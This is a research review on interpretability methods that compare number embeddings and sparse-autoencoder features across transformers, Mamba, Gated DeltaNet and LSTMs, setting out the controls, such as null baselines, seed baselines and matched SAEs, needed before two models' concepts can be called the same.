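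The main comparison used a transformer and two recurrent language models, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, each with about 320 million parameters, and a somewhat smaller LSTM. All four were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. In the best-known version of the result, kappa for the last digit is 85 percent for the transformer and 78 percent for Gated DeltaNet. The LSTM stays near chance, even though its peak at period 10 is larger than the transformer's.

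The transformer's other scores show how much a linear probe's results depend on the choice of concept. Kappa was 96.1 percent for $n \bmod 2$ but only 63.5 percent for $n \bmod 5$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 71 percent. A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by five, so merging the last-digit probe's ten answers into five would give an accuracy of at least 87 percent. But a single linear probe for $n \bmod 5$ has to put numbers ending in 3 and 8 into one class, and these may lie in separate parts of the space. As with the GRUs that stored pairs of tokens, the information was present, but not in a form that this probe could fully decode.

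### Why a peak is not enough

The numbers with remainder $r$ form a class with the mean embedding $\mu_r$. Let $\mu$ be the mean of all the embeddings. Two matrices describe how the classes are arranged:

$$S_B = \frac1T \sum_{r} (\mu_r - \mu)(\mu_r - \mu)^\top, \qquad S_W = \frac1N \sum_r \sum_{n \in C_r} (e(n) - \mu_r)(e(n) - \mu_r)^\top$$

$S_B$ measures how far apart the class means are, and $S_W$ measures how widely the members of each class $C_r$ scatter around their mean. Fu, Zhou and colleagues prove that the diagonal entries of $S_B$ sum to $\Phi_T / N$, so the power at period $T$ measures the distance between the class means exactly but is unaffected by scatter within classes.

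They use this to prove that power at period $T$ is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to classify $n \bmod T$ well. If $\Phi_T = 0$, no linear probe can do better than chance. But however large $\Phi_T$ is, there are embeddings for which even the best linear probe is hardly better than chance.

An example with the numbers 0 to 7 and two classes, even and odd, shows why it is not sufficient. Let each embedding be a single value,

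$$e(n) = (n \bmod 2) + B \lfloor n/2 \rfloor$$

where $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ is half of $n$, rounded down. The first term separates the classes, and the second scatters the members of each class:

| | Even numbers | Odd numbers | Power at period 2 | Variance within each class | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B = 0.1$ | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 2 | 0.0125 | 100% |
| $B = 1.2$ | 0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 | 1, 2.2, 3.4, 4.6 | 2 | 1.8 | 62.5% |

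In both rows, the values for odd numbers add up to 4 more than those for even numbers, so the power at period 2 is $4^2/8 = 2$. The first row has little scatter, and a threshold of 0.5 separates the classes perfectly. In the second row, the scatter is large enough that even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and no single threshold classifies more than five of the eight correctly. If the second row continued to 1,000 numbers, the best accuracy would fall to 50.1 percent, although the spectrum would still have a clear peak at period 2.

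Large scatter hurts a probe only if it lies along the direction that separates the classes. If $B\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ were a second coordinate instead of part of the same value, a probe could ignore it and classify every number correctly, however large $B$ is. The *Convergent Evolution* web page says that the two terms of its counterexample lie on independent axes, but the proof works only if they lie on the same axis.

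The other half of the theorem also needs a qualification, because power at period 2 is necessary for probes trained by logistic regression but not for every linear classifier. Suppose 0, 2 and 4 have the values −1, −1 and 2, while 1, 3 and 5 have the values 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, so there is no power at period 2. A rule that labels negative values even and positive values odd is nevertheless right for four of the six numbers. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because when the class means are equal, its loss is lowest with all weights at zero.

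In the trained networks, the LSTM's classes were about a hundredth as separable as the transformer's by Fisher's criterion, which compares the distance between class means with the scatter along the same direction. The LSTM's scatter had a variance 8,569 times as large in its widest direction as in its narrowest. The bounds that Fu, Zhou and colleagues derive allow two sets of embeddings with ten classes, identical spectra and this variance ratio to differ in separability by a factor of up to 77,000.

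### What the training text contributes

To find out where separable digits come from, Fu, Zhou and colleagues retrained the transformer after removing particular kinds of information from its training text or limiting how much of the text it could use at once:

| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4% |
| At most eight number tokens in view | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
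| At most two number tokens in view | 53.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| One number token in view | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers taken from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number drawn at random by its overall frequency | Chance |

The Fourier peaks hardly changed in any of these conditions. They remained even when every number was drawn at random, which preserves only how common each number is. This is the most direct evidence that the peaks can come from token frequencies alone.

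Taking the numbers from other documents kept them in realistic sequences but broke their connection with the surrounding words. The fall from 85.4 to 28.8 percent shows that this connection matters a great deal. The 28.8 percent must come largely from the sequences, which could include numbered lists or runs of dates. A model that never saw two numbers together still reached 45.0 percent, so ordinary words also carry information about last digits. The experiments don't show which words distinguish numbers ending in 3 from those ending in 7.

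The effects of the different signals are hard to separate completely. To limit how many numbers the model could see, the researchers divided each text into segments and blocked attention between them. Segments with fewer numbers also had fewer words, so part of the fall from 77.2 to 45.0 percent may come from the shorter context.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, describe a similar case for the months of the year. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, and they prove that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle in word-embedding models. The circle persists even when sentences that mention two months are removed, because other words also vary with the season. No one has tested whether months can have the right spectrum without being separable.

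### Optimisers and residual connections

The comparison between 85, 78 and chance mixes two training methods. An optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights. Fu, Zhou and colleagues used two of them, AdamW and Muon, but trained the LSTM only with AdamW:

| Network | Kappa with AdamW | Kappa with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1% | 85.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7% | 77.8% |
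| Mamba-2 | 80.1% | 76.7% |
| LSTM | Near chance | Not trained |

Among the networks trained with AdamW, Mamba-2, a recurrent network, does best. Changing the optimiser changes the transformer's result by 13 points, more than the 8-point gap between the transformer and Mamba-2 under AdamW. A researcher who compared a transformer trained with Muon to a Mamba-2 trained with AdamW could therefore easily mistake an effect of the optimiser for one of architecture. Another training seed might reverse the gaps of two or three points in the table.

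Even in the Muon runs, AdamW updated the embeddings and Muon updated only the other weight matrices, so the choice of optimiser affected the number embeddings only indirectly. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) offers a possible explanation for Muon's advantage. In a simplified model, networks trained with Muon separate classes by a wider margin than networks trained to the same loss with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. That would fit the results for the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, but not for Mamba-2.

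None of this explains the LSTM's failure, since the other three networks did well with AdamW too. Recurrence can't be the reason either, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are also recurrent. But both have residual connections, which add each layer's result to a running vector. The LSTM had none, so each of its 12 layers passed only its output to the next.

In an appendix to the study, adding residual connections to the same LSTM raised kappa from chance to 85 percent for telling even from odd numbers and to 39 percent for the last digit (45 percent accuracy). The ratio of the widest to the narrowest scatter fell from 8,569 to 1,048. So an LSTM can learn separable digits, and the lack of residual connections explains much of the original network's failure. The modified network still did worse than the transformer on the last digit and on $n \bmod 5$.

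Several other differences could account for the rest of the gap. Excluding embeddings, the LSTM has 101 million parameters, compared with 185 to 189 million in the other networks. It has no normalisation layers, and it was the only one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units. Its gates depend on its previous hidden state, unlike those in Mamba-2's recurrence. Testing these differences one at a time, as the researchers did with residual connections, would show whether the LSTM's form of recurrence has any effect of its own.

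Fu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original LSTM failed because of its architecture and not its capacity, since a version with four layers also failed. But that version was smaller, so its failure doesn't rule out a lack of capacity. The residual connections are better evidence, because they improved the result without adding weight matrices. They may have helped simply by making the LSTM a better language model, though. The original LSTM's number embeddings reflected little beyond how common each number is, as one would expect from a network that makes poor use of context. Comparing the networks at equal prediction loss would test this explanation.

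### Learning digits from addition

Text is not the only source of separable digits. Fu, Zhou and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on nothing but addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits each number into groups of three. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching groups and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1, the corresponding group of the sum is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

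For example, 998 + 7 gives 005 with a carry of 1. The network must therefore learn arithmetic that wraps around at 1,000, and remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 are useful for this. Kappa was nearly perfect for all three remainders with both optimisers.

When every number and every sum fitted into a single token, nothing wrapped around, and kappa stayed near chance. The spectra differed between optimisers and random seeds. With AdamW, one seed eventually learned to add pairs it had not seen in training, and the other never did. In this setting, two transformers with the same design can differ as much as two different architectures might, so comparing architectures without a seed baseline could be very misleading.

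The explanation in terms of wrapping around is incomplete. Networks that learned addition in base 15 separated remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, as expected. But in base 16, probes for the remainders stayed at chance, although the digits wrap around there too. The researchers point out that 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, so a network can split the problem into two smaller ones, whereas 16 is a power of 2 and allows no such split. That could explain why the network finds another solution, but not what that solution is.

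### Larger models and longer numbers

The controlled training runs on text all used networks of 232 to 320 million parameters. Fu, Zhou and colleagues also probed eight publicly available models with up to 671 billion parameters, and the differences in the last digit disappeared. All eight, including GPT-2, Llama-3-8B, Mamba-2.8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B, had a kappa of at least 99.4 percent. The smallest, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, scored 99.9 percent, so size alone doesn't explain the lower scores in the controlled runs.

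The models still differed on other remainders. For division by 3, kappa was 99.4 percent in Mamba-2.8B, 73.7 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and below zero in GPT-2 XL. For division by 7, only DeepSeek-V3 was clearly above chance, at 84.4 percent. These models were trained on different texts and use different tokenizers, so the scores can't show which differences come from architecture.

The main results concern embeddings, which a model looks up before it processes any context. The researchers also probed the middle layers of seven models at the last token of numbers up to 999,999. Kappa for the last digit was at least 98 percent in both transformers and recurrent models, but the last token always contains the last digit, so a model can score well without combining tokens. Every model was near chance on the remainder after division by 7, which depends on the whole number.

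A network may also represent a digit separably without using it. Fu, Zhou and colleagues took two of their transformers, one trained on the unchanged text and one on the text with random numbers, and trained both further on addition. The first, which had separable digits, learned faster. But the second also couldn't have learned anything else about numbers from its text, such as which ones are close in size, and it may have learned addition more slowly for that reason. A more specific test would be to remove only the directions that encode the last digit from the first network, then train it on addition.

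## Controls needed before calling two models' concepts the same

The number embeddings of an LSTM and a transformer have the same Fourier peaks because both networks learned from text in which round numbers are common. Some researchers expect much deeper matches. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption record the same scene, so a vision model and a language model that both capture the reality that produced their data should end up with similar representations.

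Huh and colleagues expect this convergence to increase with scale. Each additional task leaves fewer representations that a capable model could use, and a larger network is more likely to be able to form the best of them. If this holds for images and text, it should apply even more strongly to Pythia and Mamba, which learn to predict the same tokens from the same text.

Their main measure is whether two models agree on which inputs are neighbours. For $n$ inputs, let $N^X_k(i)$ be the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in model $X$. The score is

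$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert N^X_k(i) \cap N^Y_k(i) \rvert}{k}$$

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. On captioned images from Wikipedia, better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, including some trained only on images.

A high similarity score between two models' features can have causes other than a shared concept. The score may reflect a property of the text that any network would reproduce, such as the frequencies of numbers. When each feature has hundreds of thousands of possible partners, some will match by chance. Features active on a large share of tokens overlap with almost any other feature. Differences between the models or their SAEs in size, training data, tokenizer or number of dictionary entries can also raise or lower the score, whatever the architecture.

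### Chance and resolution

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which size alone raises similarity scores, one of which is the width of the activity vectors. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in the other. When the activity of both models is independent Gaussian noise, the usual version of CKA is near $d/(n+d)$, where $d$ is the vector width and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.43 for vectors of 768 entries and 0.80 for vectors of 4,096. The effect is smaller in trained models, because real activity varies mostly along fewer directions, but width still raises their scores. Neighbour agreement avoids this problem because unrelated models score $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours at any width, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours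 among 1,024 inputs.

Comparing many layers can inflate the similarity score between two models. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M have 12 × 24 = 288 pairs of layers, and the best of 288 chance scores will be higher than a typical one.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs, so that each image is paired with a random caption, and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5 percent of shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

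$$\max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour agreement is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. It connects all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links two models share. After the same correction, more capable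 models generally agreed more on these links as well. When a shared link counted fully only if its length was also similar, agreement weakened at both the local and global scales, and the trend flattened. On this evidence, models share relations among inputs more than they share distances.

Neighbour agreement also depends on the number of inputs to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision model with a language model using ten neighbours per input. Agreement fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Ten out of 1,024 is roughly the nearest one percent, so two models can agree by grouping cars with cars. In the larger set, a car photograph's nearest neighbours may show cars in the same pose, while its caption's nearest neighbours describe the same model of car.

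Agreement between models of the same modality stayed stable as the set grew, so the measure alone does not explain the drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share broad categories but not fine distinctions. They also found that agreement with vision models levelled off among recent, stronger language models.

Comparing two language models on the same text is easier than comparing images with text, so these results don't contradict the high scores between Pythia and Mamba. They do suggest two controls for comparing language models: a score for shuffled inputs, and a text varied enough to contain close alternatives to each concept. An essay about cheesecake, for example, contains few close alternatives to "cheese".

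Even a well-corrected similarity score doesn't explain why two models agree. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and the data it receives, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement fully. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two models represent the same thing, and proposes a more task-based analysis.

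### What SAEs find in untrained networks

Comparing a trained network with one that has random weights can separate what the network learned from what its input supplies. Even an untrained network receives a consistent vector for each token, so it may already have a feature for a particular word.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A separate language model described each feature, then used the description to predict which tokens activate it. In many settings, especially in larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that the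 input no longer identified the token.

In trained models, however, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A good description score therefore doesn't show that a feature was learned, but a feature that responds to many different words is better evidence of learning.

The closest matches between Pythia and Mamba are mostly features for single tokens. Untrained versions of both models, with the same tokenizer, might share many of these. Wang and colleagues replaced Mamba's SAEs with random ones to measure how well features match by chance, but they did not measure how well features would match if Mamba had learned nothing. That would require training SAEs on an untrained Mamba and repeating the search.

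Some other measures do separate trained from random networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed test on a random GPT-2, the share of features that recur in nearly every run collapsed, although automatic descriptions could still score well on that network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in transformers' raw dimensions, without an SAE. None of 175 tested features reached the threshold in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. The random models still averaged scores of 0.60 to 0.68, above the chance level of 0.5, which the paper attributes to similarities among the input embeddings.

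An SAE can also score well when parts of it are random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some of their weights restricted. In one version, the dictionary entries stayed fixed at random values. In another, the vectors that detect the features were fixed, and in a third, the entries could move only a little from their random starting points. These SAEs came close to ordinary ones on standard tests:

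| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Running the Pythia–Mamba search with such SAEs would give a stricter baseline than fully random ones, because they still learn to reconstruct the activity.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE types explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths, recovered 43 percent. If SAEs for Pythia and Mamba behave similarly, both dictionaries will contain the frequent features and lack many rare ones. Comparing them could then overstate how much the models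 have in common.

### A match rate of 99.98 percent

Nagaraj and colleagues reported almost complete agreement between Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M. They compared SAE features from the middle layer of each model on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, recording only whether a feature was active at all on each token. If $A$ is the set of tokens that activate a Mamba feature and $B$ the set that activate a Pythia feature, their Jaccard overlap is

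$$J = \frac{\lvert A \cap B \rvert}{\lvert A \cup B \rvert}$$

A Mamba feature counted as aligned if its highest overlap with any of Pythia's 32,768 features exceeded 0.35. All but three of Mamba's 12,288 features met this threshold.

Identical features would have an overlap of 1, but the best overlaps were all between 0.234 and 0.412. Even in the best pair, most of the tokens that activated either feature did not activate both. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing this range and had no random baseline to show how much unrelated features would overlap.

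That overlap depends on how often the features are active. Suppose a Mamba feature is active on 35 of 100 tokens and a Pythia feature on all 100. Both are active on 35 tokens and at least one is active on 100, so the overlap is 0.35, whatever the Mamba feature represents. With an always-active partner, the overlap simply equals the other feature's firing rate. More generally, if two features are independent and have firing rates $p$ and $q$, their expected overlap is about

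$$J = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

| Firing rate of one feature | Firing rate of the other | Overlap if they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.002 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 35% | 100% | 0.35 |
| 40% | 74% | 0.35 |
| 52% | 52% | 0.35 |

The overlap grows with either rate, so the unrelated partner with the highest overlap will tend to be the one that is active most often.

Densely active features could therefore explain the whole result, although this is an inference because Nagaraj and colleagues don't report firing rates. If Pythia's dictionary had one feature that was always active, Mamba features with firing rates between 23 and 41 percent would produce the observed range even if the two models had nothing in common.

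The range of overlap scores is some evidence for this explanation. A feature for a punctuation mark should overlap almost perfectly between two models with the same tokenizer, and Wang and colleagues found many correlations above 0.95, but no overlap here exceeded 0.412. SAEs also usually have some features that are never active or have no good match, but no feature here scored below 0.234.

On the other hand, if every Mamba feature were active on 35 percent of tokens, about 4,300 would be active at once, which the sparsity penalty in SAE training should prevent. Some features also look specific. One is most active on the "External links" headings near the end of Wikipedia articles. But a feature can respond strongly to headings and very weakly to a third of all other tokens. It would then look specific in its strongest examples but dense in the overlap, which counts any activity above zero.

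The recorded activity would be enough to run this control. Shifting Pythia's record by several thousand tokens relative to Mamba's would preserve the firing rates, but the two records would no longer line up on the same tokens. If the best overlaps stayed near 0.35, they would not be evidence of shared concepts. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest sampling random pairs of features as a baseline in future work, but this would be too lenient. Their reported scores are the best of 32,768 candidates, so the baseline needs the same search for the best match. Correlation, which Wang and colleagues used, is less affected by how often features fire, since independent features have an expected correlation of zero at any firing rate.

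Nagaraj and colleagues call their thresholds descriptive and their support for shared features preliminary. They also acknowledge that the unequal dictionary sizes may distort the results. Pythia's larger dictionary gives each Mamba feature more possible partners, which may inflate the match rate. Mamba's smaller dictionary may force unrelated patterns into one feature.

The second problem affects their main example of a difference between the models. One Mamba feature responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in Spanish text, while its closest Pythia feature responds only to line breaks after certain times in tables. They hypothesize that Mamba's limited memory causes this mixture. Training a larger SAE on Mamba would show whether the mixed feature splits into separate features.

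### A withdrawn feature count

Unequal SAEs also affected a study of market data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer Mamba and a four-layer transformer on about 21 years of share prices and economic indicators, then looked for SAE features selective for rising, falling or sideways markets. In an earlier version of the study, they had found 283 such features in Mamba and 170 in the transformer, and interpreted the difference as an advantage for Mamba.

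Roy and colleagues withdrew these counts because the two SAEs read vectors of different lengths. When both SAEs read 256-entry vectors and had 1,024-entry dictionaries, the counts were 115 and 20. Matching the SAEs increased the ratio from 1.7 to almost 6, so a mismatch can hide a difference as well as create one. The new counts are still problematic because the models differ in depth and the paper elsewhere lists only 67 active features in Mamba's last layer. The 115 must therefore come from a different SAE or a different way of counting.

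Mamba had more selective features than the transformer, but both models were essentially at chance in recognising market conditions when the labels did not overlap with their inputs. Mamba's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.343 and the transformer's was 0.313, compared with 0.315 for random guessing. Roy and colleagues therefore treat the feature counts only as a description of how activity is spread across features.

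The earlier version also reported an F1 score of 1.00 for reading market conditions from Mamba's features. But the labels came partly from variables that were also inputs to the model, and an additional training task taught Mamba the labels directly. Without these aids, the score on the same labels fell to 0.398. An SAE on an untrained Mamba scored 0.364, and a simple classifier on the raw inputs scored 0.435, so the SAE features added nothing to what the inputs contained. A similar control for language models would be a classifier given only the last few tokens. It would show how much of a detector's success at finding a remembered word or a story pattern depends on nearby words.

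### Controls in the main studies

None of the main comparisons between recurrent networks and transformers includes all the controls these cases require. In the table below, a null baseline is any score that shows what to expect without shared learning.

Wang and colleagues have the best baselines but did not intervene on the features they matched. Arora and colleagues intervened, but they studied small networks on artificial tasks. Bosco and Srinivasan came closest to a causal test of a shared concept by moving the refusal direction from transformers into recurrent models, but refusal was the only concept they tested.

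| Study | Same training data | Same size | Seed baseline | Null baseline | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Pythia and Mamba | Yes | Nearly (160M and 130M) | Yes, one other Pythia | Random SAEs | On induction in Mamba, not on matched features |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Nearly (Pythia's text had duplicates removed) | No (70M and 130M) | No | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues, language models | No | No | No | No | In LLaMA-3 only |
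| Paulo and colleagues, Mamba and BTLM | Yes | Nearly (2.8B and 3B) | No | Chance level for probes | Steering, with separate vectors for each model |
| Arora and colleagues | Yes, artificial sequences | Same width and number of layers | No | Runs with a corrupted key | Yes |
| *Convergent Evolution*, models trained on text | Yes | Nearly (all around 300M) | No, but scores average three seeds | Token frequencies | No |
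| Roy and colleagues | Yes | Same width, different depth | No | Untrained Mamba and random guessing | Removing features, in Mamba only |
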